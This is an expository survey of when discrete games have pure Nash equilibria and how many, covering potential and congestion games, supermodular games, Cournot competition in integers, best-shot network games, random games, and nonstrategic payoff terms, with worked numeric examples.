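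If the influence between each pair of players is symmetric, an equilibrium exists because the players' attempts to reduce their own costs cannot form a cycle. Suppose each of three players has a cost of 2xᵢ times the number of others who choose 1, minus 2xᵢ. The potential is 0 if all three make the same choice and −2 if they split two to one, so all six uneven splits are equilibria. The players' aims still conflict, since no split lets every player differ from both of the others.

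### Congestion games

Rosenthal's theorem concerns players who share resources, such as roads. Each player controls one indivisible unit of traffic and chooses a route. A road *k* used by *n* players costs each of them cₖ(n), and a player pays the sum over the roads on its route. If nₖ players use road *k*, the potential is

P = Σₖ [cₖ(1) + cₖ(2) + … + cₖ(nₖ)].

P is a potential because, when one player changes route, it changes by the same amount as that player's cost. On each road the player leaves, the sum loses its last term, which equals the player's previous cost on that road. On each road the player joins, the sum gains a term equal to the player's new cost there. The terms for roads on both routes do not change. The proof does not require costs to rise with traffic or to be positive.

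In the earlier example of six travellers with private routes and a shared road, P is

(8 + 9 + … + (7 + n)) + 40(6 − n)

when *n* of them use the shared road. Each additional user adds at most 13 and removes 40, so P is lowest when all six share, at 63.

A congestion game can also have equilibria that do not minimise its potential. In another of Rosenthal's examples, two travellers start at the same point and each can take either of two roads. Each traveller on a road pays the square of the number of travellers using it. Traveller 2 also pays a toll of 1 to get from the second road to its destination. In one equilibrium, traveller 1 takes the first road and traveller 2 takes the second, at costs of 1 and 2. Neither gains by switching, because sharing a road would cost either of them 4. Swapping roads gives another equilibrium, in which each pays 1. The potential is 3 in the first equilibrium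 and 2 in the second.

The theorem fails for the dispatcher who controls two vehicles because the dispatcher can gain from a move that raises the potential P. When all three vehicles are on their direct roads and the dispatcher sends one of its two through B, that vehicle's cost rises from 6 to 11, and P also rises by 5. But the dispatcher's other vehicle now has the road to itself, so its cost falls from 6 to 0, and the dispatcher's total cost falls by 1. A separate driver would have stayed on the direct road, and with separate drivers the original routes are an equilibrium.

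In *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, Gairing, Lücking and colleagues survey how far the theorem extends. Igal Milchtaich allowed players to have different costs for the same resource, as long as each player uses only one. These games always have a pure equilibrium, but some contain cycles of improving moves and so have no potential. In other games, players have different weights, and a heavier player adds more to the traffic on each road it uses. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, even when all players travel between the same two points.

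A pure equilibrium is again guaranteed for weighted players if the cost of each road is linear in its total load. Suppose road *k* costs aₖ per unit of load. Define a function that adds up, over all roads, aₖ/2 times the sum of the squared load and the squared weights of the road's users. When a player of weight *w* joins a road with load L, the function rises by aₖw(L + w), which is *w* times the player's cost on that road. The function therefore falls whenever a player changes roads to lower its own cost.

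Congestion games originated in the study of traffic, but Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as one. This includes the quantity game.

### Monotone best responses

The second main argument uses order instead of a potential. It applies to games with strategic complements, in which a higher choice by one player never makes it less attractive for another to raise their own. When each player chooses one integer from a range, this means that the extra cost to player i of raising their choice by one, cᵢ(xᵢ + 1, x₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), never rises when another player's number rises. Payoffs then have increasing differences, and the game is called supermodular.

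Increasing differences imply that a player's lowest best response never falls when the other players raise their numbers. Any smaller choice was already strictly worse than that response, and the others' increase cannot reduce its disadvantage.

Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem then gives existence. It concerns ordered sets in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as a grid of integers within limits. Any rule that maps such a set to itself and preserves the order has a fixed point, and there is a least and a greatest one. For a finite grid, a direct proof is short:

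1. Start with everybody at the lowest choice, and let all players switch to their lowest best responses. Nobody can go down.
2. Repeat. The profile was higher than before or the same, so the new best responses are too.
3. The numbers only rise and the grid is finite, so the process stops. It stops at a profile in which everybody is playing a best response.
4. Any equilibrium is at least as high as the starting profile. Since best responses preserve the order, it remains at least as high at every step. The process therefore ends at the least equilibrium.

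If players start from their highest choices and repeatedly switch to their highest best responses, they reach the greatest equilibrium. In every other equilibrium, each player's choice lies between their choices in the least and greatest equilibria.

This proof does not use convexity. For example, in one of Sagratella's games from the discussion of rounding, each player chooses an integer from −1 to 2. As player 2's number rises from −1 to 2, player 1's best responses are −1, −1, 1 and 2. They skip 0 but never decrease, so the order is preserved. The least equilibrium is (−1, −1), the greatest is (2, 2), and (1, 1) lies between them.

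In a common application, two firms compete by choosing whole-number prices, and each firm's demand is a − bp + cq, where *p* is its own price and *q* its rival's. If its unit cost is *d*, its best price before rounding is (a + bd + cq)/(2b). When the products are substitutes, *c* is positive, so each firm wants to charge more when its rival does.

*"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* credits Donald Topkis (1979) and Xavier Vives (1990) with results on when best responses converge in games with strategic complements. Convergence can depend on the starting point and the timing of moves. When both players in the matching game want to match, simultaneous best responses from (0, 1) lead to (1, 0) and back, although (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria.

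### Reversing the order

In the quantity game, both players have the same best-response table, and each wants a lower number when the other's is higher. The argument therefore does not apply directly, but it does if we relabel player 2's choices as *z* = 9 − *y*. A higher *z* then makes player 1 want a higher *x*, and a higher *x* makes player 2 want a higher *z*.

| Other player's number (z or x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
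|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response (x or z) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In the new labels, a player's best response never falls as the other player's choice rises, and the four equilibria are (3, 3), (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6). Starting from (0, 0), simultaneous best responses pass through (1, 1) and (2, 2) and stop at (3, 3), which is (3, 6) in the original labels. Starting from (9, 9), they stop at (6, 6), which is (6, 3) in the original labels. The order argument therefore gives the two equilibria that do not minimise the potential.

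The same reversal works for any two-player game with decreasing differences in which each player chooses one number. It does not make the parity game supermodular, because one player there wants to move in the same direction as the other, while the other wants to move in the opposite direction. Reversing one player's numbers only swaps these roles.

Relabelling also fails with three players whose interests all run in opposite directions, because each player would have to be on the opposite side from both others and there are only two sides. An equilibrium may then not exist, as the ring of three players shows. *Discrete Fixed Point Theorems and the Nash Equilibrium* builds the relabelling into the order by giving each player a sign, +1 or −1, that determines whether a larger number counts as higher or lower.

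Sagratella applies the idea to individual variables, which must split into two groups, and one player's variables may be in different groups. Each variable must have its own fixed range. Raising a variable must never make it less attractive to raise another in the same group, or more attractive to raise one in the other group. In each player's cost function, any term that includes other players' variables must be linear in the player's own. If one group starts at its lower limits and the other at its upper limits, players can always choose best responses that never move a variable back toward its starting limit, so they reach an equilibrium.

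In one of his examples, two players control two integers each, and each player has one variable in each of the two groups. The game is not supermodular as written, but reversing the variables in one group makes it so. The class also includes price competition between two firms whose products are complements, such as printers and ink. A higher price for one product reduces demand for the other, whose seller responds by lowering its price.

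The separate ranges matter because the order argument depends on being able to raise several variables together, which a capacity limit can prevent. In the knapsack game, a player can carry either item but not both, so the combination at least as high as each of these choices is unavailable.

### Symmetric games with discrete concavity

A game is symmetric if all players have the same choices and exchanging two players' choices also exchanges their payoffs. Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, prove that a finite symmetric game with integer choices has a pure equilibrium if its payoff functions are integrally concave. A payoff function is integrally concave if a particular extension of it to fractional profiles is concave. Each fractional profile is a weighted average of the corners of the unit cube around it, often for more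 than one set of weights. The extension applies each set of weights to the payoffs at those corners and takes the highest result. The theorem also guarantees an equilibrium in which no two players' choices differ by more than one.

The proof starts with all players choosing the lowest number and raises them together. If nobody wants to move at some common number, that profile is an equilibrium. Otherwise, there must be some *z* at which everybody wants to go up, while at *z* + 1 everybody wants to go down. Now raise the players from *z* to *z* + 1 one at a time. By symmetry, all those who have moved have the same incentive, and so do all those who have not. Integral concavity ensures that when one player moves up by 1, no other player switches straight from wanting to go up to wanting to go down. At some point, both groups are therefore content to stay.

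The quantity game illustrates the argument. Add 4.5y² − 72y to player 1's cost and 4.5x² − 72x to player 2's. This does not change their incentives, since the terms added to each player's cost depend only on the other player's quantity. Both costs then equal P, whose negative is integrally concave. At (4, 4) each player wants to raise their quantity, and at (5, 5) each wants to lower it. Raising only player 1's quantity from (4, 4) gives (5, 4), which is an equilibrium.

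Neither symmetry nor integral concavity alone guarantees a pure equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric but has none, and the matching game is integrally concave but has none. Every game with two options per player is integrally concave because its grid is a single cube, so every symmetric game of this kind meets both conditions and has a pure equilibrium.

A weaker form of concavity does not guarantee a pure equilibrium either. Iimura and Watanabe show this with a symmetric two-player game in which each player chooses 0, 1 or 2 and the payoffs lie on a concave surface. The table gives a player's payoff for each combination of choices.

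| | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own choice 0** | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| **Own choice 1** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Own choice 2** | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The best responses to 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 0 and 1, respectively. These form a cycle, so no pure equilibrium exists. A player choosing 1 wants to move up if the other chooses 0 and down if the other chooses 1. Integral concavity rules out this kind of sudden reversal.

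### Copositive conditions

*Copositive Duality for Discrete Markets and Games* (Guo, Bodur and Taylor, 2021) reformulates games in which players control both binary and continuous variables. Each player minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints that do not depend on the other players. For each player, the paper adds a matrix X of new variables that represent the products of pairs of the player's own variables. The part of the cost that was quadratic in the player's own variables becomes linear in X. The hard part of the problem is then the requirement that X be completely positive, meaning that it equals a matrix with no negative entries multiplied by its own transpose.

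The reformulated strategy sets are convex and compact, so the classical theorem guarantees that the reformulated game has a pure equilibrium, but the "binary" variables may take fractional values there. Guo and colleagues prove that the original game has a pure equilibrium if the constraints satisfy a technical property, the quadratic part of each player's cost in its own variables is convex, and some equilibrium of the reformulated game has every binary variable equal to 0 or 1. If the last condition fails, the original game has no pure equilibrium.

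This makes the condition more of an exact test than a shortcut. In the matching game, the only equilibrium of the reformulated game has both players at ½, which confirms that there is no pure equilibrium. The last condition can be replaced by a requirement that every player have a unique best response at the equilibrium of the reformulated game. Unique best responses to integer choices are not enough, since each player in the matching game has a unique best response to 0 and to 1, but not to ½. The reformulated problems are convex but still NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Applying the test to a large game can be as hard as searching for an equilibrium directly.

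## How many pure equilibria a discrete game can have

A potential function or monotone best responses guarantee at least one pure equilibrium, but they do not determine how many there are. If players can be indifferent between choices, there is no useful upper limit. For example, if each player's payoff is the same in every profile, then every profile is an equilibrium.

The number of strict equilibria does have a limit. When all the other players' choices are fixed, at most one of a player's options is a unique best response, so at most one of the resulting profiles is a strict equilibrium. Two players with ten options each can therefore have at most ten strict equilibria, and *n* players with two options each can have at most 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of all profiles. A two-option game reaches this limit if every player receives 1 when an even number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Any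 change by a single player makes the even number odd, so every profile with an even number is a strict equilibrium.

### Why whole numbers multiply equilibria

The quantity game has one equilibrium with fractions, (4.5, 4.5), and four with integers. The extra equilibria exist because a player who can move only in whole units has no reason to correct a small error. To see how large an error can persist, write the costs as

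c₁ = ½ax² + bxy − kx

c₂ = ½ay² + bxy − ky.

In the quantity game, *a* = 9, *b* = 7 and *k* = 72. The coefficient *a* measures how fast a player's marginal cost rises with its own number, and *b* how fast it rises with the other player's. We assume that both are positive and *a* is larger. At the relaxation's equilibrium, both players choose *k*/(*a* + *b*), which is 4.5 here.

Now let player 1 choose 4.5 + d and player 2 choose 4.5 − d. The lowest point of player 1's parabola is at 4.5 + (b/a)d, so player 1's number differs from it by

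d − (b/a)d = d(a − b)/a.

With fractions, player 1 would move unless this difference were zero, which leaves only d = 0. With integers, player 1 stays as long as the difference is at most half a unit, because no other integer is then closer to the lowest point. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is an equilibrium exactly when

|d| ≤ a / (2(a − b)).

For the quantity game, the limit is 9/4. Since 4.5 + *d* must be an integer, *d* can be ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and so on, and only ±0.5 and ±1.5 are within the limit. These values give the four equilibria that Sagratella lists.

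There are no other equilibria, because every equilibrium must satisfy x + y = 9. If both numbers are also shifted by *s*, the condition becomes |s|(a + b) + |d|(a − b) ≤ a/2. An integer pair with any other sum has |s| of at least ½, so the first term alone exceeds a/2.

The table below keeps *a* at 9 and varies *b*, with *k* adjusted so that the relaxation's equilibrium stays at (4.5, 4.5).

| Cross-effect b | Limit on \|d\| | Number of integer equilibria |
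|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 10 |

At *b* = 8, every pair of numbers that sums to 9 is an equilibrium. A wider range of numbers allows more equilibria. With *b* = 8.9, a range from 0 to 199 and the relaxation's equilibrium at (99.5, 99.5), there are 90 integer equilibria. If the range keeps widening, the number of equilibria grows without limit as *b* approaches *a*.

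When *b* equals *a*, player 1's best response to *y* is 9 − *y*, so all pairs that sum to 9 are equilibria even when fractions are allowed. When *b* is slightly smaller, the relaxation has only one equilibrium, but players far from it gain little by moving towards it. The difference *a* − *b* is also the constant *m* in the strong monotonicity condition, so a game can satisfy that condition and still have many integer equilibria if *m* is small.

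A finer unit does not remove the extra equilibria. If the players of the quantity game may choose multiples of one half, there are five equilibria, with quantities from 3.5 to 5.5. If they may choose multiples of one tenth, there are also five, with quantities from 4.3 to 4.7. The limit on |d| shrinks in proportion to the unit, so the equilibria move closer together while their number stays about the same.

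### Whole units in Cournot's model

Todd (2013), in *Computation, Multiplicity, and Comparative Statics of Cournot Equilibria in Integers*, studied the same question for any number of firms. The firms sell one good at a price that falls linearly as total output rises. Each firm's production cost has a linear term and a squared term, neither negative. Under these assumptions, the relaxation has exactly one equilibrium.

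In this model, the own-effect *a* is at least twice the cross-effect *b*, so the limit on |d| is at most 1. Two identical firms therefore never differ by more than two units in an integer equilibrium. The quantity game does not belong to this class, because matching its coefficients would require each additional unit to cost less to produce than the one before.

With more firms, the number of equilibria can still be very large. Suppose ten firms face a price of 7 minus total output, and each has a constant unit cost between 1 and 2. If five firms make one unit each, the price is 2 and all five make a profit. A sixth unit, whether from a new firm or an active one, would lower the price to 1, below every firm's cost. Any five of the ten firms can therefore be active, which gives 252 strict equilibria. If every unit costs 1.5, the relaxation has only one equilibrium, in which each firm makes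 half a unit.

This is a variant of Todd's own example. In Todd's version every unit costs exactly 1, and ties add more equilibria, for a total of 1,662 with ten firms. The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of firms. With 20 firms and a price of 12 minus total output, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten active firms.

The firms' total output varies much less. Todd proves that it takes at most two values across all integer equilibria, and that these are adjacent integers. An observer who knows the costs and the demand can therefore predict total output to within one unit, but not which firms will produce it.

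However, with *n* firms, that total can differ from the relaxation's by up to *n*/2 units, and Todd shows that this bound cannot be improved. In one example, 100 identical firms face a price of 1,101 minus total output, and a firm's first unit costs 1,000.50. In the only integer equilibrium, each firm makes one unit, sells it for 1,001 and earns 0.50. In the relaxation, each firm makes just over half a unit, and total output is about 52. If the price is instead 1,001 minus total output, the relaxation's total drops only to about 48, but no firm makes anything in the integer equilibrium. In each case, all 100 rounding errors go in the same direction, so they add up.

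Errors by many firms can also shift a single firm's output a long way. Todd constructs a market with 41 firms, 40 of which have steeply rising costs. In the relaxation, each of these 40 makes about half a unit, which leaves almost no demand for the remaining firm. With integers, in one equilibrium the 40 make nothing and the remaining firm makes ten units. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Timmermans, 2016) extends Todd's bounds to firms that compete in several markets at once.

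### One contributor per neighbourhood

Binary choices on a network can also produce many equilibria. In the best-shot game, each player decides whether to contribute to a good that its neighbours can use too, such as a tool they can borrow. Contributing costs *c*, between 0 and 1, and a player receives 1 if it or a neighbour contributes. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (2010) describes the game as a discrete case of a model by Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton.

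If no neighbour contributes, a player's best response is to contribute, which gives a payoff of 1 − c instead of 0. If a neighbour contributes, the best response is not to contribute, which gives 1 instead of 1 − c. So in an equilibrium, no two contributors are neighbours, and every non-contributor has a neighbour who contributes.

A set of nodes in a network is independent if no two of them are neighbours, and it is maximal if no other node can be added without breaking this rule. The sets of contributors in equilibrium are exactly the maximal independent sets of the network, as *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) states. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Bramoullé and Kranton with the proof.

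Every network has at least one such set, which can be built by starting with no contributors and adding players who have no contributing neighbour, one at a time, until there are none left to add. All the equilibria are strict, because a player's two options never have the same payoff.

In a ten-player star, one central player is linked to nine outer players, who have no other links. If the central player contributes, no outer player does. If the central player does not contribute, no outer player has a contributing neighbour, so all nine contribute. The star therefore has two equilibria, one with a single contributor and one with nine. If all ten players are linked to each other instead, there are ten equilibria, each with a different single contributor.

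Networks made of separate triangles have the most pure equilibria. Each triangle needs exactly one contributor, who can be any of its three members, so a network of *n* players in n/3 triangles has 3^(n/3) equilibria. With 30 players, that is 59,049.

No network of *n* players has more than 3^(n/3), which can be proved by induction on the number of players:

1. Take a player *v* with the fewest neighbours, and call that number *d*. Every maximal independent set contains *v* or one of its neighbours, since *v* could otherwise join.
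2. This gives d + 1 candidates. Take any one of them, *w*, and remove *w* and its neighbours from the network. At least d + 1 players leave, because *w* has at least *d* neighbours.
3. Each maximal independent set that contains *w* consists of *w* and a maximal independent set of the remaining network. By induction, there are at most 3^((n−d−1)/3) of these.
4. Adding up over the candidates gives at most (d + 1) · 3^((n−d−1)/3) sets. This is at most 3^(n/3), because no positive integer *k* is greater than 3^(k/3). The two are equal at k = 3, which is why triangles reach the bound.

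The bound is about 1.44ⁿ, much lower than the general limit of 2ⁿ⁻¹ for strict equilibria, which is about 537 million for 30 players.

### Games with random payoffs

One way to study how many pure equilibria a game typically has is to draw its payoffs at random. Each player's payoff in each profile is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

If all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the choice of a player *i* with mᵢ options in any given profile is the best response to the other players' choices with probability 1/mᵢ. These events are independent across players because they involve different payoffs, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 1 divided by the product of all the mᵢ. That product is also the number of profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, however many players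 and options there are.

The number of pure equilibria varies around this average. With two players and two options each, there are 16 equally likely patterns of best responses. Twelve have one pure equilibrium, two have two, and two have none, as in the matching game. The chance of at least one is therefore 7/8.

In larger games, the distribution of the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which describes counts of rare, nearly independent events. The probability of exactly *k* equilibria approaches 1/(e · k!), or about 37% for none, 37% for one and 18% for two, which leaves 8% for three or more. The chance of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, trace the limit to earlier work, including a 1990 proof by Powers for games in which at least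 two players have a growing number of options. The same limit holds when the number of players grows.

### Ties and tolerance

The result changes if payoffs can tie. Amiet and colleagues give each of N players two options and let α be the probability that two independently drawn payoffs are equal. A player is content with its current choice if the alternative is worse or equally good, which has probability (1 + α)/2. With 2ᴺ profiles, the expected number of pure equilibria is

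2ᴺ · ((1 + α)/2)ᴺ = (1 + α)ᴺ.

Amiet and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each payoff was −1 or 1 with equal probability, so α was 0.5. They drew 100 games for each N from 2 to 15, and the average number of equilibria closely followed 1.5ᴺ, which is about 438 of the 32,768 profiles at N = 15. They also prove that, for large N, the number of equilibria is approximately normally distributed around this mean, with a standard deviation of about (1 + α)^(N/2), or 21 for N = 15.

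A game can therefore have very many equilibria that still make up a tiny share of all profiles. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games*, put the number close to 1.5¹⁰⁰ for 100 players with the same α. That is about 4 × 10¹⁷ equilibria, or roughly one in every three trillion profiles.

Almost none of these equilibria are strict. The expected number of strict ones is (1 − α)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows. In a typical equilibrium of a large game with ties, many players are indifferent, so a small change in payoffs could give one of them a reason to switch actions.

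Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, draw payoffs from the integers 1 to ρ and find that whether ties matter depends on how ρ compares with the number of players. With two options each, the probability of a tie, α, is 1/ρ, so the expected number of equilibria is (1 + 1/ρ)ᴺ. For 100 players, this is about 1.01 if ρ is 10,000, 2.7 if ρ is 100, and 13,800 if ρ is 10. If ρ grows faster than the number of players, the Poisson limit still holds. If it grows more slowly, the chance of at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1.

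Ties have a similar effect in two-player games. In a win-lose game, every payoff is 0 or 1, so any profile that gives both players 1 is an equilibrium. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, let each payoff be 1 with probability *p*. If both players have *n* options, the chance that no profile gives both of them 1 is (1 − p²)^(n²). For n = 100 and p = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A pure equilibrium is also very likely when *p* is so small that nearly all payoffs are 0, because some profile then usually leaves neither player able to get a 1 by switching.

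Ignoring small gains has the same effect as ties. Suppose payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, each player has two options, and players ignore gains of up to ε. Two payoffs are within ε of each other with probability 2ε − ε², which replaces α in the formula. With ε = 0.05 and 50 players, the expected number of ε-equilibria is about 105, compared with one exact equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that, for any fixed positive ε, the chance that an ε-equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

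### When the players' payoffs are related

According to Amiet and colleagues, Rinott and Scarsini (2000) studied games in which payoffs are independent across profiles but the players' payoffs within each profile have a common correlation. As the number of players or options grows, the number of pure equilibria grows without limit if the correlation is positive and approaches zero if it is negative. The Poisson limit applies only when the correlation is zero.

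Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, give an exact formula for a related model. In each profile, the two players' payoffs are identical with probability *p* and independent otherwise. Where they are identical, the profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in both its row and its column. With K options each, that means the highest of 2K − 1 payoffs. The expected number of equilibria is therefore

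pK²/(2K − 1) + (1 − p).

With a probability p = 0.1 of shared interests, the expected number of pure equilibria is 1.4 for ten options and about 51 for a thousand. Even when this probability is small, the expected number grows without limit as the number of options increases.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares five relationships between two players' payoffs. The table gives the expected number of pure equilibria when both players have *n* options.

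| Relationship between the payoffs | Expected number | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric: exchanging the players' choices exchanges their payoffs | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 |
| Antisymmetric: the exchange also reverses the signs | 1 − 1/n | 0.9 |
| Zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | 0.0001 |
| Common interest: both always receive the same payoff | n²/(2n − 1) | 5.3 |

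In a symmetric game, the extra equilibria come from the *n* profiles in which both players make the same choice. There, both players are in the same position, so if one is playing a best response, the other is too. Each of these profiles is therefore an equilibrium with probability 1/n instead of 1/n². In an antisymmetric game, these profiles are never equilibria, because the best available payoff for one player is the worst available for the other. Karelas and colleagues prove that the number of equilibria in antisymmetric games still approaches the same Poisson distribution as in independent games.

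### What random payoffs leave out

These averages are a baseline for judging how a game's structure affects its number of equilibria. The quantity game is symmetric and has four pure equilibria, about twice the average of 1.9 for a random symmetric game of its size. But it also has a potential, which makes it comparable to a common-interest game, where the average is 5.3, so four is not unusual for a game with a potential.

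The four equilibria are more unusual in their positions, since they are neighbours on the line x + y = 9, while those of a random game are scattered over the grid. A random game's payoffs are drawn independently, so the payoffs from choosing 4 and 5 are unrelated, but in most games with integer choices, neighbouring numbers have similar payoffs. Amiet and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Takahashi, which found that random two-player games have a much larger expected number of pure equilibria when best responses never decrease.

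The 63% figure describes games drawn at random from a continuous distribution, not how often a pure equilibrium exists in practice. Every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, but such a draw has probability zero of producing a congestion game. Pradelski and Tarbush note that the same is true of games that meet known conditions for approximate equilibria, such as each player having limited influence on the others. Results about those games therefore don't imply the results about random games, or the reverse.

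Payoffs can also be random in a game on a network, where each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and its neighbours' choices. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that if the network is sufficiently well connected, the distribution of the number of pure equilibria still approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The many equilibria of the best-shot game therefore depend on its particular payoffs as well as on local interaction.

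In sparse networks, the average number of pure equilibria can be very misleading. Suppose 100 players form 50 separate pairs, and each pair plays an independent random game with two options per player. The expected number of pure equilibria is still 1, but the whole game has one only if every pair does, and the chance of that is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.13%. The average is still 1 because the few games that have any equilibria have nearly 800 on average.

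Results about the correlation between the players' payoffs are also hard to apply to a game with a given payoff formula, because terms that depend only on the other player's choice can change the correlation greatly without affecting the equilibria. In the version of the quantity game where both costs equal the potential, the correlation is 1. Adding 10,000y to player 1's original cost and 10,000x to player 2's brings the correlation across the grid close to zero. Both versions have the same four equilibria.

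Random games can also be a poor test of methods for finding equilibria. *GUARD* (2025), a proposal for more realistic test games, notes that random two-player games often have an equilibrium in which each player mixes between only two options, which makes them easier to solve than many real problems.

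## Why a player's global optimum may not be an equilibrium strategy

A player's global optimum is the strategy profile it would pick if it could decide for everybody. That profile may not be an equilibrium, even if the game has many pure equilibria, and sometimes the player's own strategy in it appears in no equilibrium.

At a player's global optimum, its own choice is always a best response, because if it could do better by changing that choice, the profile would not be its optimum. The profile therefore fails to be an equilibrium only if some other player could do better by changing its own choice.

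### Two kinds of disagreement

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1's global optimum is to defect while player 2 cooperates, for a payoff of 3. This is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would gain 1 by defecting too. But player 1 also defects in the game's only equilibrium, so aiming for its global optimum still leads it to play its equilibrium strategy. Only player 2's choice differs between the two outcomes.

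In the quantity game, player 1's cost is 4.5x² + 7xy − 72x, so player 1 does best when player 2 chooses 0. Player 1's best choice is then 8, which makes (8, 0) its global minimiser, at a cost of −288. This is not an equilibrium, because player 2 has a cost of 0 there and could lower it to −14 by choosing 2. Nor is 8 an equilibrium strategy, since the four equilibria use only the numbers from 3 to 6.

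In the knapsack game, only player 2's global optimum includes its own equilibrium strategy. Player 1's highest payoff, 7, requires both players to take item 2, but in the only equilibrium both take item 1 and player 1 gets 2. Player 2 gets its highest payoff, 4, by taking item 1 when player 1 does not. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would then take item 1 as well.

Every player's global optimum can also be an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, another of Apt's examples, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 if both go to the event they prefer, 1 if both go to the other event, and 0 if they go separately. Both players' global optima are equilibria, but they are different equilibria.

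| Game and player | Global optimum | Is it an equilibrium? | Is the player's own part an equilibrium strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes, either player | Both go to its preferred event | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, either player | It defects, the other cooperates | No | Yes |
| Knapsack game, player 2 | Only player 2 takes item 1 | No | Yes |
| Knapsack game, player 1 | Both take item 2 | No | No |
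| Quantity game, player 1 | (8, 0) | No | No |

In a game without a pure equilibrium, such as the parity game, both answers are no for every player.

### Terms that depend only on the others' choices

An equilibrium depends on how a player's cost changes when that player moves. A global optimum also depends on how the cost changes when the others move. One can therefore alter the optimum without touching the equilibria. Take any function hᵢ of the others' choices and add it to player *i*'s cost:

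c′ᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + hᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

When player *i* compares two of its own choices, the others' choices are fixed, so the extra term is the same for both and cancels out. The term therefore doesn't change any best response or equilibrium. The argument also covers mixed strategies, a result that *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) credits to Morris and Ui (2004).

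Suppose, for example, that player 1 in the quantity game receives a licence fee of 32 for every unit that player 2 sells. This subtracts 32y from player 1's cost. The global minimiser of that cost moves from (8, 0) to (1, 9), where the cost is −292.5, but the four equilibria stay the same.

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call such terms nonstrategic. They split every finite game into a nonstrategic part, a part with a potential, and a "harmonic" part that contains the cycles of conflict found in games like rock-paper-scissors. In the nonstrategic part, a player's own strategy does not affect its payoff (*Decomposition of games*, 2019).

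If *n* players have *m* choices each, listing all the payoffs takes n · mⁿ numbers, so the space of such games has n · mⁿ dimensions. The nonstrategic part, which has no effect on the equilibria, accounts for n · mⁿ⁻¹ of them, or one in *m*, which is half when choices are binary.

The prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma only because of a nonstrategic term in the payoffs. In Apt's version for *n* players, a player receives *k* for each other player who cooperates, plus *l* if it defects, where k(n − 1) > l > 0. With two players, k = 2 and l = 1, this gives the table above. The first term is nonstrategic because it depends only on the other players' choices. Without it, each player would receive *l* for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so the profile in which everybody defects would be a global optimum for every player.

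Nonstrategic terms can make any best response the player's part of a global optimum, but they cannot do so for any other choice. To prove the positive half, suppose that choice *a* is a best response of player *i* to the others' choices *b*. Change player *i*'s cost in two ways:

1. Subtract the lowest cost that the player could achieve against whatever the others have chosen. What remains is the player's regret.
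2. Add 1 if the others' choices differ from *b*.

Both changes depend only on the others' choices. The new cost is never negative and is zero at (a, b), so (a, b) is a global optimum.

Adding a nonstrategic term can make (*a*, *b*) a global optimum for player *i* only if *a* is already a best response to *b* in the original game. At a global optimum, *a* has the lowest cost among player *i*'s choices when the others choose *b*, and the added term is the same for all of those choices.

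In the quantity game, each number from 1 to 8 is a best response by player 1 to some choice by player 2, so any of them could be player 1's part of its global optimum, but 0 and 9 could not. Nonstrategic terms can also make a player's global optimum an equilibrium. If player 1 receives a bonus of 150 whenever player 2 chooses 3, player 1's global minimiser becomes (6, 3), at a cost of −294, and that profile is an equilibrium.

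### Equilibria that look good or bad for everybody

The nonstrategic terms also affect whether an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other profile makes some player better off without making anyone worse off. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only these terms can make the pure equilibria coincide with the Pareto-optimal profiles.

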